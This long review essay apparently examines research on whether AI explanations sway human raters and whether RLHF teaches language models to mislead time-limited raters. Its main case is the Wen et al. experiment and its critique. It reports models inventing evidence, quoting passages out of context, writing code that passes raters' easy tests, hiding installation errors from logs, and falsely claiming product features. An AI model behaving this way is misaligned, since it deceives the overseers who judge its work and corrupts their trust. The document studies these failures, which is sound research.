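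The researchers produced the reasons by having GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because". They then selected the most coherent results to test false explanations at their most convincing. False verdicts on headlines changed beliefs significantly more when they came with an explanation, both raising belief in false headlines and lowering belief in true ones. False explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably protected.

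Danry and colleagues did find that participants gave less credence to a false explanation when its claims, even if true, would not have supported the verdict. They apparently responded to the content to some extent, as Kim and colleagues' participants did when an explanation contradicted itself.

The headlines are more reliable evidence than the trivia. One of the published trivia examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and counts an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are in fact orange. If the experiment used the item in that form, anyone who believed the "deceptive" explanation was right. It is also unclear how far the result applies to approval rates, because the researchers measured shifts in belief along a scale, and a person can move from 1.5 to 2.5 and still consider a statement false.

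*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) compared AI predictions alone with predictions plus supporting explanations over a longer series of decisions. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses. Each participant worked through 30 problems, deciding on each one first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. Everyone saw the AI's confidence as a percentage and learned the correct answer after each problem, as in the study by Bansal and colleagues. Participants also rated their trust in the AI after each problem.

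Always showing an explanation made the doctors' final decisions less accurate. Explanations helped when the researchers showed them only when a person's trust had fallen below 5 out of 10. At those times, people rejected less of the AI's correct advice, and their accuracy rose by 10 to 19%. This fits the idea that an explanation mainly makes people more willing to agree, which would help someone who distrusts a fairly reliable AI but not someone who already trusts it too much. Even without explanations, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

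Each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public. When an explanation appeared, and only then, participants had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final decision, to encourage them to read it. In a separate test, Srinivasan and Thomason found that a forced ten-second pause made people with high trust less likely to follow wrong advice, so the wait may have offset part of any harm the explanations did.

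### ChatGPT as a fact-checker

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with the evidence itself as aids for judging claims. Crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool other people, and half of the claims used were false. Eighty online workers, 16 in each of five conditions, judged 20 claims each.

Some people saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims, and the researchers compared people's accuracy on those claims with their accuracy on the rest.

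| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two opposing arguments | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation agreed with it 65% of the time. They were therefore right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help. But the group with no help didn't see ChatGPT's verdict either, so this gap combines the effect of the verdict with the effect of the explanation, and the verdict alone might also have misled people.

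People spent 1.01 minutes on a claim when they read an explanation and 2.53 minutes when they read the passages, with about the same overall accuracy (74% and 73%). The time saved would appeal to anyone who pays raters by the hour. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with the explanation made more mistakes than people with the passages, and when it was right, they made fewer. If raters' verdicts are used in training, accepting wrong answers is the more worrying mistake, because it rewards the model for its own errors.

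Compared with the explanation, the two opposing arguments raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims that it got right. If agreement with ChatGPT's verdict counts as approval, d′ is about 0.74 for the explanation and 0.76 for the opposing arguments. People became less inclined to side with ChatGPT, but hardly better at judging when it was right. With 16 people per condition, the true difference in d′ could be considerable in either direction.

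Si and colleagues asked participants to explain their decisions. In 40.7% of the cases where participants correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York City. Participants could notice that the explanation supported the claim without knowing anything about Hughes, and they did.

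### Length, tone and missing steps

Some features of a text affect how readily people accept its answer but not how likely the answer is to be correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Each model had first chosen an answer, then written an explanation for it in response to a second prompt. The models answered between 50% and 63% of the questions correctly, depending on the model.

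People who read the models' usual explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the added length did not improve accuracy. Raters who take length as a sign of quality are probably relying on experience with human writers, who tend to have more to say about things they know, whereas a language model can write at length about anything.

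Steyvers and colleagues also found that the usual explanations left out useful information about the model's confidence. The probability that a model assigned to its chosen answer separated correct from wrong answers better than participants could. When the researchers matched the wording at the start of the explanation to this probability, so that less probable answers came with less certain language, participants became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This shows that the content of an explanation matters and that the usual explanations can be improved. Because every participant saw some explanation, the results can't show whether people would have done better with none.

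Confident wording seems to discourage people from looking for mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 online workers one AI moral judgment about an image and a short description, along with the reasoning behind it. The researchers had checked that the original reasoning was sound and then, in most cases, added one flaw. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and how much they agreed with the judgment.

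People flagged 69.0% of the texts that contradicted themselves, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those that left out an important step, compared with 15.5% of the texts with no flaw. The corresponding d′ values are about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for inventions and 0.7 for omissions. The flaw in the list of Olympic Games that stops before 2024 is an omission, the hardest kind to notice because a reader can catch it only by thinking of something that isn't there. Omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning that the researchers collected from six current models.

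Rewriting the text in a confident tone lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5% but had no clear effect on their agreement with the verdict. The percentages appear to include texts without a flaw, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues found the largest effect for omissions, which suggests that people also missed real flaws.

Participants who missed a flaw edited into the reasoning agreed with the verdict about as much as those who had read sound reasoning. Participants who noticed the flaw agreed less. Noticing it may have lowered their agreement, but people who disliked the verdict may also have searched harder for flaws. This second explanation is more likely for moral verdicts, which the experiment used, than for answers about chemistry. Every participant saw the reasoning, so the experiment measures how well people find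 errors in a justification but can't show whether they would be better off without one.

### Why the results differ

The studies with an answer-only condition broadly agree that people are more likely to accept an AI's answer when it comes with an argument. Kim and colleagues and Danry and colleagues each found this for wrong answers about matters of fact, with several hundred participants or more. Kim, Si, Danry and Park and their colleagues all found that people respond to faults they can see in the text itself, such as a contradiction.

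The studies differ on how much justifications help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations raised d′, a measure of this ability, by about 0.06 in Kim and colleagues' pooled results, while post-hoc arguments raised it by 0.28 in the study by Palod and colleagues. The estimate from the smaller study is uncertain enough that the true effects could be the same. If they do differ, the proportion of wrong answers is not the reason, because it was half in both studies. That proportion matters more for the overall accuracy figures in the study by Si and colleagues, where ChatGPT was right about most claims.

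Rater knowledge is a better candidate explanation. Most participants in both studies didn't know the answers, but Kim and colleagues had selected questions on which people's hunches were misleading, so an argument for a wrong answer supported something participants already half believed. Few people have a hunch about the value of an integral, but Palod and colleagues' participants had studied some mathematics and science and could follow part of a solution even when they couldn't have produced it.

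The type of question may matter as much. An argument that reaches the wrong value for an integral must contain a bad step, which a reader who knows some mathematics may notice. An argument that skin contains more water than lungs can rest on a single false number, which looks the same as a true one. If this is right, a justification helps raters when the error has to appear in the reasoning, and mostly persuades them when the error can be a false fact that they can't look up. That would explain why links to sources helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment, since they let participants check the facts. But the two studies also differed in the models that wrote the text, the participants' education and the question participants had to answer, so this explanation is a guess until someone tests both types of question on the same raters.

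The writer's aim also matters. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), Łajewska and Balog had 21 online workers compare pairs of AI responses, one well supported and one weaker. Without notes, the workers trusted the better response more in 84 of 300 comparisons. When the researchers added truthful notes, such as a warning that a response had no traceable source, the number rose to 165. The notes came close to identifying the better response, so the improvement is unsurprising. The post-hoc arguments in the other experiments could not have guided people this way, because the researchers had asked a model to defend whatever answer they gave it.

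## Did training on human approval teach models to mislead time-limited raters?

In the main experiment on this question, training on human approval did teach models to mislead time-limited raters. Raters approved far more wrong answers after the models were trained, although the models were no more accurate. But the researchers trained the question-answering models under conditions where a good argument could earn reward and a correct answer mostly couldn't, so the experiment shows little about how often ordinary training would have the same effect.

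None of the studies described so far trained a model on raters' verdicts, so they did not test whether such training makes a model's justifications better at winning approval for wrong answers.

### How approval can rise without correctness

Wen and colleagues trace the danger to the gaps between true correctness, a hurried person's rating and the proxy score used in training. Developers train on the proxy because experts with no time limit are too expensive to consult on every response, and even hurried raters can't supply enough scores.

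Let p be the share of a model's answers that are correct. The share that raters approve is then:

approval = p × h + (1 − p) × f

As long as raters approve correct answers more often than wrong ones, approval can rise only if p, h or f rises. Developers hope for a higher p and would also welcome a higher h. But a higher f also raises approval, and a reward based on approval alone does not distinguish among the three increases.

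Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its training reward without getting better at what the reward was supposed to measure. It is often easy to spot. Wen and colleagues mention a model that learned to write barely readable summaries that scored high on word overlap. People who saw the summaries could reject them.

A model that exploits human raters' weaknesses is harder to catch than one that exploits only the training proxy. It is also harder to produce by accident, because a trick that works on the proxy must also happen to work on people. A trick could plausibly work on both when the proxy is a reward model, since the reward model may share the raters' weaknesses.

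Other researchers have deliberately trained models to fool a checker. Wen and colleagues studied whether models also learn to do this when nobody intends it, under what they called a standard RLHF pipeline. Much of the later dispute is about whether their pipeline was standard.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a result about raters who see only part of what an AI did. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages during the installation. If the installation then fails, the log doesn't show the failure, and the rater can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it. A rater who thinks hidden failures are unlikely will prefer this log to one with an error message, so training rewards the assistant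 for hiding its errors.

The general result needs two quantities. G is the true value of what the AI did, and G_obs is the value the rater expects after seeing the visible part. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns to reward G_obs, because that is what the rater's choices reflect. The rater's mistake in any one case is either an overestimate or an underestimate:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

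E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

It follows that G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. If the behaviour that looks best to the rater differs from the behaviour that is truly best, switching from the truly best behaviour to the one that looks best raises the average G_obs and lowers the average G, so the gap between them grows. The gap can grow only if the average overestimate rises, the average underestimate falls, or both.

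Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the AI looks better to the rater partly because the rater's average overestimate has risen. They call it overjustification when the rater's average underestimate falls but the true value falls too, because the AI gave up something useful to make a good impression. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and then plan the next steps, but instead explains it in more detail for the whole hour, which leaves the advisor better informed but the student without a plan. In the software example, an assistant whose rater suspects it of skipping steps might produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

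The same quantities can be calculated when raters judge only whether an answer is correct. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that raters approve, and h the share of correct answers that they approve. If correct answers and approvals count as 1, and wrong answers and rejections as 0, the average overestimate is (1 − p) × f, the share of all answers that are wrong but approved. The average underestimate is p × (1 − h), the share that are correct but rejected. If training raises approval while p stays the same, at least one of f and h must rise. A rise in f is deceptive inflation, while a rise in h helps the rater, though it may come from long justifications that take time to read.

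The theorem describes the result of perfect training on unlimited data. It doesn't establish how close real training comes to that result or how large the effect is. It also assumes that raters judge sensibly from what they can see, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. The proof covers only raters who lack access to some of the information, whereas Wen and colleagues' raters lacked time. The two situations are similar, though, because someone with three minutes for a long passage will miss most of it.

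### Two tasks and three training runs

For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Groups of three to five people had decided the correct answers with no time limit. The researchers kept two options per question, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to pick an option and argue for it.

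They started from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and trained it to imitate 531 answers with arguments from an earlier study of debate on the same stories. They then trained it further with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, in two separate runs with different reward models:

- The task-specific reward model had learned from 8,525 human judgments of answers to QuALITY questions with arguments attached. The people who made those judgments had no time limit.
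- The general reward model had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see two models' responses to their own prompt and pick the better one.

For the programming task, the researchers used APPS, a set of problems with an average of about 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests. The starting model was DeepSeek-Coder 7B, trained to imitate the reference solutions.

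Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how people checked programs. People wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest of the problem's own tests, those that the starting model's programs passed most often. This proxy agreed with individual raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

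The human raters took part only after the models were trained. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers to questions. They saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's answer with its argument, and had three minutes to decide. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. The researchers started with 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, then removed those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed blindly with the model's arguments, so the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than average.

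Raters didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice. They earned more for correct verdicts, for example $3 instead of $1.50 on the question task. They rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

### More approval for wrong answers

Approval rose in all three runs, and correctness barely changed.

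| Training run | Change in approval | Rater error rate, before and after | f, before and after | Raters who made more errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 90% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, cites the experiment as evidence that RLHF can push a model into a persuasive style. It reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points after training with the general reward. The researchers tested each model on 250 questions, so a change that small could easily be due to chance. The safest reading is that training didn't make the model more accurate.

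Wen and colleagues calculated f only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift toward harder questions can't explain the rise. Each run seems to have had about 100 such items, which gives the change in f a standard error of about 7 points. The changes were 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points. The programming result is the least certain because it depends on only ten raters. The rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 in both question-answering runs).

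Wen and colleagues don't report h, the share of correct answers that raters accepted, but we can estimate it roughly from their other figures. If p is the share of answers that were correct and f is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, the error rate is p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × f. Approval minus the error rate is then p × (2h − 1). Since p hardly changed and was about half on the question task, h rose there by about 2 points with the general reward and fell by about 10 with the task-specific reward. For programs, h stayed about the same.

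The raters approved many more wrong answers but hardly any more correct ones, whereas style A in the invented example makes raters readier to approve both. These raters therefore got worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. With the task-specific reward, their error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. It isn't obvious why more persuasive arguments would not also raise approval of correct answers.

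Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. On the question task, raters used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. They were also more confident in their mistakes after the model was trained. On the question task, more raters were 100% sure that a wrong answer was correct. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in raters who were 75% sure, perhaps because programmers know that a program can always have a bug they haven't found.

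To check whether the proxies were responsible, the researchers also trained models on true correctness. On the question task, the model earned reward only for picking the correct option, and on the programming task only for passing every test. People judged the results on 160 of the 250 items. Correctness improved, and f rose much less than it had with the proxies. The question-answering model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure". That makes sense, since the arguments didn't affect the reward. The programming raters became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

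### What changed in the arguments and programs

Earlier experiments found that people often reject a wrong answer when its explanation contradicts itself. Training seems to have removed many of these contradictions. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their reasoning errors were less obvious.

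The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence looked more relevant after training. Raters had often noticed that the earlier evidence was nonsense or supported the other option. When answering a question about open-access publishing, for example, the trained model made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. The model also quoted the passage out of context. These quotations are particularly hard to catch in three minutes, because a rater who looks them up will find them in the passage.

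Training changed the programs in ways that made their errors harder to catch with the raters' usual checks. Raters often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, such as a line that reads the item before the first item in a list, and the trained model wrote less code like that. Its wrong programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on running tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the problem's tests but every test the rater wrote. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the problem's tests but was easier to reject because its layout made the error easy to find.

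The model had never seen the raters' tests. But it was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, and raters wrote easy tests too. We should expect this reward to produce programs that handle simple inputs and fail on difficult ones.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method was nearly perfect at detecting faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on their own model. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a detector tested on models deliberately trained to mislead will catch the errors their raters miss.

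### What the models did not get to read

The strongest challenge to the experiment is *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted in December 2025. They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning the question task with the general reward, using the original code. As before, the reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly.

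Chandna and colleagues then noticed that their trained models picked the same option, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released also picked B 88.5% of the time. A model that nearly always picks the same letter isn't answering the questions, so Chandna and colleagues looked for the reason in the code.

They found that during training the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can handle only 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was unavoidable, but not this much. To check how much this mattered, they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories and judge whether the shortened version still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o rated 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set as insufficient. These ratings come from a single model, but it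 answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so it was clearly able to do the task.

The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the options and the model's answer with its argument, but no part of the story. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples without the story. Neither could check a quotation, and they could judge whether an answer was right only by how plausible it sounded. The model in training could rarely work out the correct answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it anyway, so the model was left to guess and argue well.

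Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper doesn't mention any of this. An appendix table does leave the story out of the reward models' inputs. But it also leaves the story out of the inputs for the model in training, which was given the beginning, so a reader could hardly have worked out what happened.

They found milder problems in the programming task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was harder to read. Even so, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

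### The repeated training run

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the question task with the general reward and three changes. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can handle much longer texts. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also changed the instructions to make the model reason before answering and to warn the reward model not to trust quotations that didn't match the story.

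With all three changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose. In the original run, accuracy had started at about 52% and ended at about 50%. When the model could find the correct answer and the reward model could recognise it, training made the model better at the task.

This doesn't show which change mattered. Chandna and colleagues ran one more test that kept the new model and instructions but went back to shortened stories and a reward model that saw no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories were necessary for the improvement. But the reward hacking, in which accuracy fell while the reward rose, didn't come back. The older model or the original instructions must therefore have contributed to it, but the researchers didn't test those separately. They still write in their summary that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text, which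 their own test contradicts.

That test also defines reward hacking narrowly. In the original experiment, the worrying result was that people approved more wrong answers while accuracy stayed about level. A model whose accuracy stays near chance could still be learning to write more convincing arguments. Only human raters could show whether it was, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They also retested only one of the three training runs, partly because each attempt needed eight expensive processors for about three days.

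Their case against the experiment is still strong because it rests mainly on what the code did and much less on the new runs. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how much that incentive affects models in ordinary training, and they think the reported effects are probably much too large.

### The original authors' reply

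In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, Wen and colleagues say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They describe the work as a model organism, a model that researchers build to have a problem so that they can study it. They never instructed the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception, so they consider the effect on human raters unintended.

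They defend leaving out the story as a way to simulate a person who has no time to check a long text, and point out that judges in earlier debate studies on the same stories couldn't read them either. They say that common training software cuts texts in the same way as the shortened stories. They add that the largest AI companies may have the computing power to avoid this, but many others don't.

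The comparison with a hurried rater is reasonable up to a point, but the judges in those debate studies had help that the reward models lacked, such as a tool that confirmed whether a quotation was genuine. The reply also doesn't fit well with the original paper, which presented the result as emerging naturally from standard practice and contrasted it with studies that had built in the problem. The defence of the flawed judge doesn't cover the shortened stories, which affected the model in training. Hurried raters are a normal part of RLHF, but a developer who wants correct answers would normally let the model read the full text it is asked about.

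A more limited finding survives the critique. If a reward can't depend on whether an answer is right, training can produce arguments that persuade both the reward model and people. The arguments persuaded human raters even though they had access to the full story, which the reward models never did. That should concern any developer whose raters don't have time to check arguments against the source. The critique leaves open how common such conditions are in practice, and it hardly affects the programming result.

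The run trained on true correctness complicates the critique a little. It probably used the same shortened stories. If so, the model improved despite the missing text, perhaps by learning from the minority of questions it could still answer or from the wording of the options. That would mean the missing text made correct answers hard to learn, but not impossible.

### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the human study in published work, with either the original models or newer ones. In the closest later work, *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models as shopping assistants that helped customers choose between three products. The assistant could see every feature specified in the product data, but the customer had to ask about them. Another language model played the customers, chose a product and rated the conversation. Separately from this rating, the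 researchers scored each purchase. A product that lacked what the customer needed scored −1, and any other product scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

When simulated customers rated the assistant before finding out what they had bought, their satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell, eventually below zero. One trained assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although neither did. When the customers learned how the purchase had turned out before giving their rating, satisfaction and value rose together.

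This result avoids the main objection to the question task, because the assistant had the information it needed to be truthful and only the customer lacked it, as in the theory of Lang and colleagues. But the training feedback came from a language model, not from people. Liang and colleagues also ran a study in which human participants made better choices and were more satisfied with the assistant trained on delayed ratings. That study supports their remedy, but it doesn't measure how often people approve a wrong answer.

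*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar pattern. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply to more than 80%, and on a shopping benchmark the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. The ratings again measured satisfaction, not correctness.

The models in the experiments by Wen, Chandna, Liang and their colleagues had seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. A more capable model might gain less from misleading raters, because it can more often earn approval by being right. But it would also write better arguments when it is wrong. We can't tell from the existing experiments which effect matters more.

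### What follows for bare answers

Wen and colleagues showed every rater on the question task an argument, never just the chosen option. Their experiment therefore compares arguments from before and after training, and can't show whether raters would have done better with only the answer and three minutes to search the passage themselves. With the task-specific reward, raters without arguments probably couldn't have done much worse, since the raters who read them did worse than guessing.

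Hiding arguments could matter more during training than afterwards. If the reward depends only on the chosen option, a more persuasive argument doesn't increase it, and the run trained on true correctness did produce unconvincing arguments. But that run used an answer key. The reward models in the other runs had no story to check answers against, so from bare answers they could only have learned to favour whichever option sounded more plausible.

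The programming task shows that leaving out prose doesn't always protect raters, because the programs misled them without any accompanying argument. More demanding tests would have helped. The researchers defined a wrong program as one that failed at least one of the problem's own tests, so a rater who ran all of those tests would have rejected every wrong program without having to understand the code.

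## What does a rater lose when the reasoning is removed?

A rater who sees only an answer loses any reasoning that might have changed their mind about it. They will tend to reject correct answers that seem wrong and approve popular misconceptions. They also can't notice when a model has reached a correct answer through faulty steps. Hiding the reasoning does stop a model from persuading raters to approve wrong answers, but a developer has to weigh that protection against these losses.

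### Why surprising answers suffer most

Raters who can't test a bare answer have little to compare it with except their own beliefs. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x cents, the bat costs x + 100 cents. The total, 2x + 100, must equal 110, so the ball costs 5 cents.

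Suppose a model answers this puzzle with "5 cents", but the rater believes the ball costs 10. The rater could check the model's answer in seconds by adding 5 cents to $1.05, but someone who feels sure sees no reason to. A justification that includes the addition shows them the check.

Mentioning the right answer seems to help little. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick used a version of the bat-and-ball problem with prices of $110 and $100, for which the correct answer is $5, and asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5 before responding. Most still answered $10, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023). In another version, the question stated that the answer was $5 and told people to enter the number 5. 23% failed to do so, according to the forum post *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, but some of them probably weren't reading, so this result is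 weaker evidence about belief. Meyer says on the website of CUHK Business School, where he works, that first conclusions can stick even when people gave them little thought and simple logic contradicts them.

A second puzzle allows a rough estimate of the effect on ratings. Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that it cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The correct answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she is unmarried, the married Paul is looking at her.

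Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, put this question to 215 people online. Only 28 (13%) said yes, while 175 (81%) said it cannot be determined. If the same people had rated bare answers and approved only the one they believed, the approval rate would have been 13% for the correct answer (h) and 81% for the popular wrong one (f). A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to score the wrong answer higher, so a language model that had solved the puzzle would receive less reward than one that hadn't.

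### The same answer with and without an argument

Not all real raters would be so stubborn, since some people defer to a source they trust. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, measured how much deference changes people's answers and how much an argument adds. Their online participants answered the Paul and Linda puzzle, received some information and could then change their answer. The percentages cover only participants whose first answer was "cannot be determined".

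| What people saw after their first answer | Switched to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen "yes" | 0% |
| The same figures, with an argument for each answer | 62% |
| The experimenters said that "yes" was correct | 39% |
| The same statement, with an argument for "yes" | 78% |

The last two rows come closest to the situation of a rater who sees a correct answer with or without its reasons. The argument doubled acceptance, and with slightly more than 50 people in each group, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. People who had read the argument also understood the answer better. Among those who accepted the answer, 63% of those who had read the argument could then give a complete one themselves, compared with 32% of those who had only the experimenters' word.

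The 39% probably overstates how often people would accept a bare answer from an AI. The experimenters knew the solution and told people it was correct, whereas raters are asked to judge because the model may be wrong. People also defer less when they haven't seen evidence of skill for themselves. In *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (2019), most people adopted an expert's answer to a perceptual task after seeing evidence of the expert's skill first-hand, but significantly fewer did so after only reading a description of that evidence. Raters who never learn whether their verdicts were right get little first-hand evidence about a model's skill.

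An argument persuades more people when it is complete. In another of Claidière and colleagues' studies, some participants read an argument that spelled out both possibilities for Linda's marital status, and 49.6% of those who had been wrong switched. Of those who read an incomplete argument, such as a remark that the answer holds whatever her marital status, only 22.2% switched. A developer who shortens justifications to save raters' time may therefore cut the part that persuades them.

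Claidière and colleagues also tested 226 students in 12 groups. Half of the groups could see their neighbours' answers but not talk, and this did not speed up their improvement on either puzzle. In the groups that could talk, the correct answer spread quickly, in one case from 2 of 14 students. One group in which nobody had found the answer stayed wrong throughout. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that most people, even specialists, expect group discussion to help less than it does.

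### Good arguments against confident beliefs

Trouche and colleagues tested whether people accept any argument, even one for a wrong answer, by showing them an argument against whatever answer they had given. Other participants had written the arguments in an earlier session. In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris tried the bat-and-ball puzzle and two similar ones. Students with a wrong answer switched to the correct one in 18 of 40 cases (45%) after reading an argument for it. Students with the correct answer read an argument for a wrong one in 35 cases and never switched. On the Paul and Linda puzzle, 65 of the 166 people with a wrong answer (39%) switched to the correct one, and none of the 19 people with the correct answer switched.

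Neither experiment had a group that saw the opposing answer without an argument, so these percentages can't show how much the argument contributed. But one of the control tests suggests that people followed the logic. In that test, the puzzle asked whether a married person is looking at another married person, which really cannot be determined, and people saw the same two arguments. Only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly switched.

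People who were surer of their wrong answer to the original puzzle were no less likely to give it up, and those who thought more highly of their reasons were more likely to (46% compared with 30%). A developer therefore can't assume that a good argument won't change a confident rater's mind.

The fact that nobody switched to a wrong answer is less reassuring than it looks, because the people who resisted bad arguments had already solved the puzzle, and most people hadn't. Someone who already believes the popular wrong answer will approve it with or without an argument. On puzzles like these, f has little room to rise, so adding an argument mainly raises h.

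### Why the effect may be smaller with AI answers

The people who wrote these arguments mostly believed them. They were explaining how they had reached an answer, and those who were wrong usually gave the obvious bad reason. A language model can write a fluent argument for any answer it gives, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment, training made a model's arguments for wrong answers harder to fault. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes group discussion as helpful when members disagree but share the same incentives, and a model rewarded for approval does not share the rater's.

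People can also recognise the puzzles' solutions once someone shows them, because verifying an answer requires only the question and some arithmetic or logic that adults already know. Trouche and colleagues discuss problems for which good arguments work less well. When the correct answer depends on a concept that people lack, such as Bayes' theorem, they have no particular reason to find the better argument more convincing. In an experiment with ten-year-olds, pupils with the correct answer convinced their group in 14 of 15 cases on two arithmetic problems, but in only 8 of 13 on a third, about buying and selling a stamp, where the most confident pupil often prevailed whether or not their answer was correct.

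Factual questions are even less like the puzzles, because raters can't verify a date or quantity by thinking alone. Acceptance doubled in the Paul and Linda study, a much larger gain than Kim, Palod and their colleagues found with AI answers. That result is better read as what a sound argument can do under favourable conditions than as a forecast for ordinary rating work.

### Which machine-written reasons help

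Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested what the reasoning contributes without the answer. Online workers answered a question, read a language model's justification without seeing the model's answer, and answered again. Some questions were yes-or-no and depended on several facts, and the others were multiple-choice science questions. Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer.

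| Majority's answers before and after reading | Yes-or-no questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after ("useful") | 17.8% | 15.3% |
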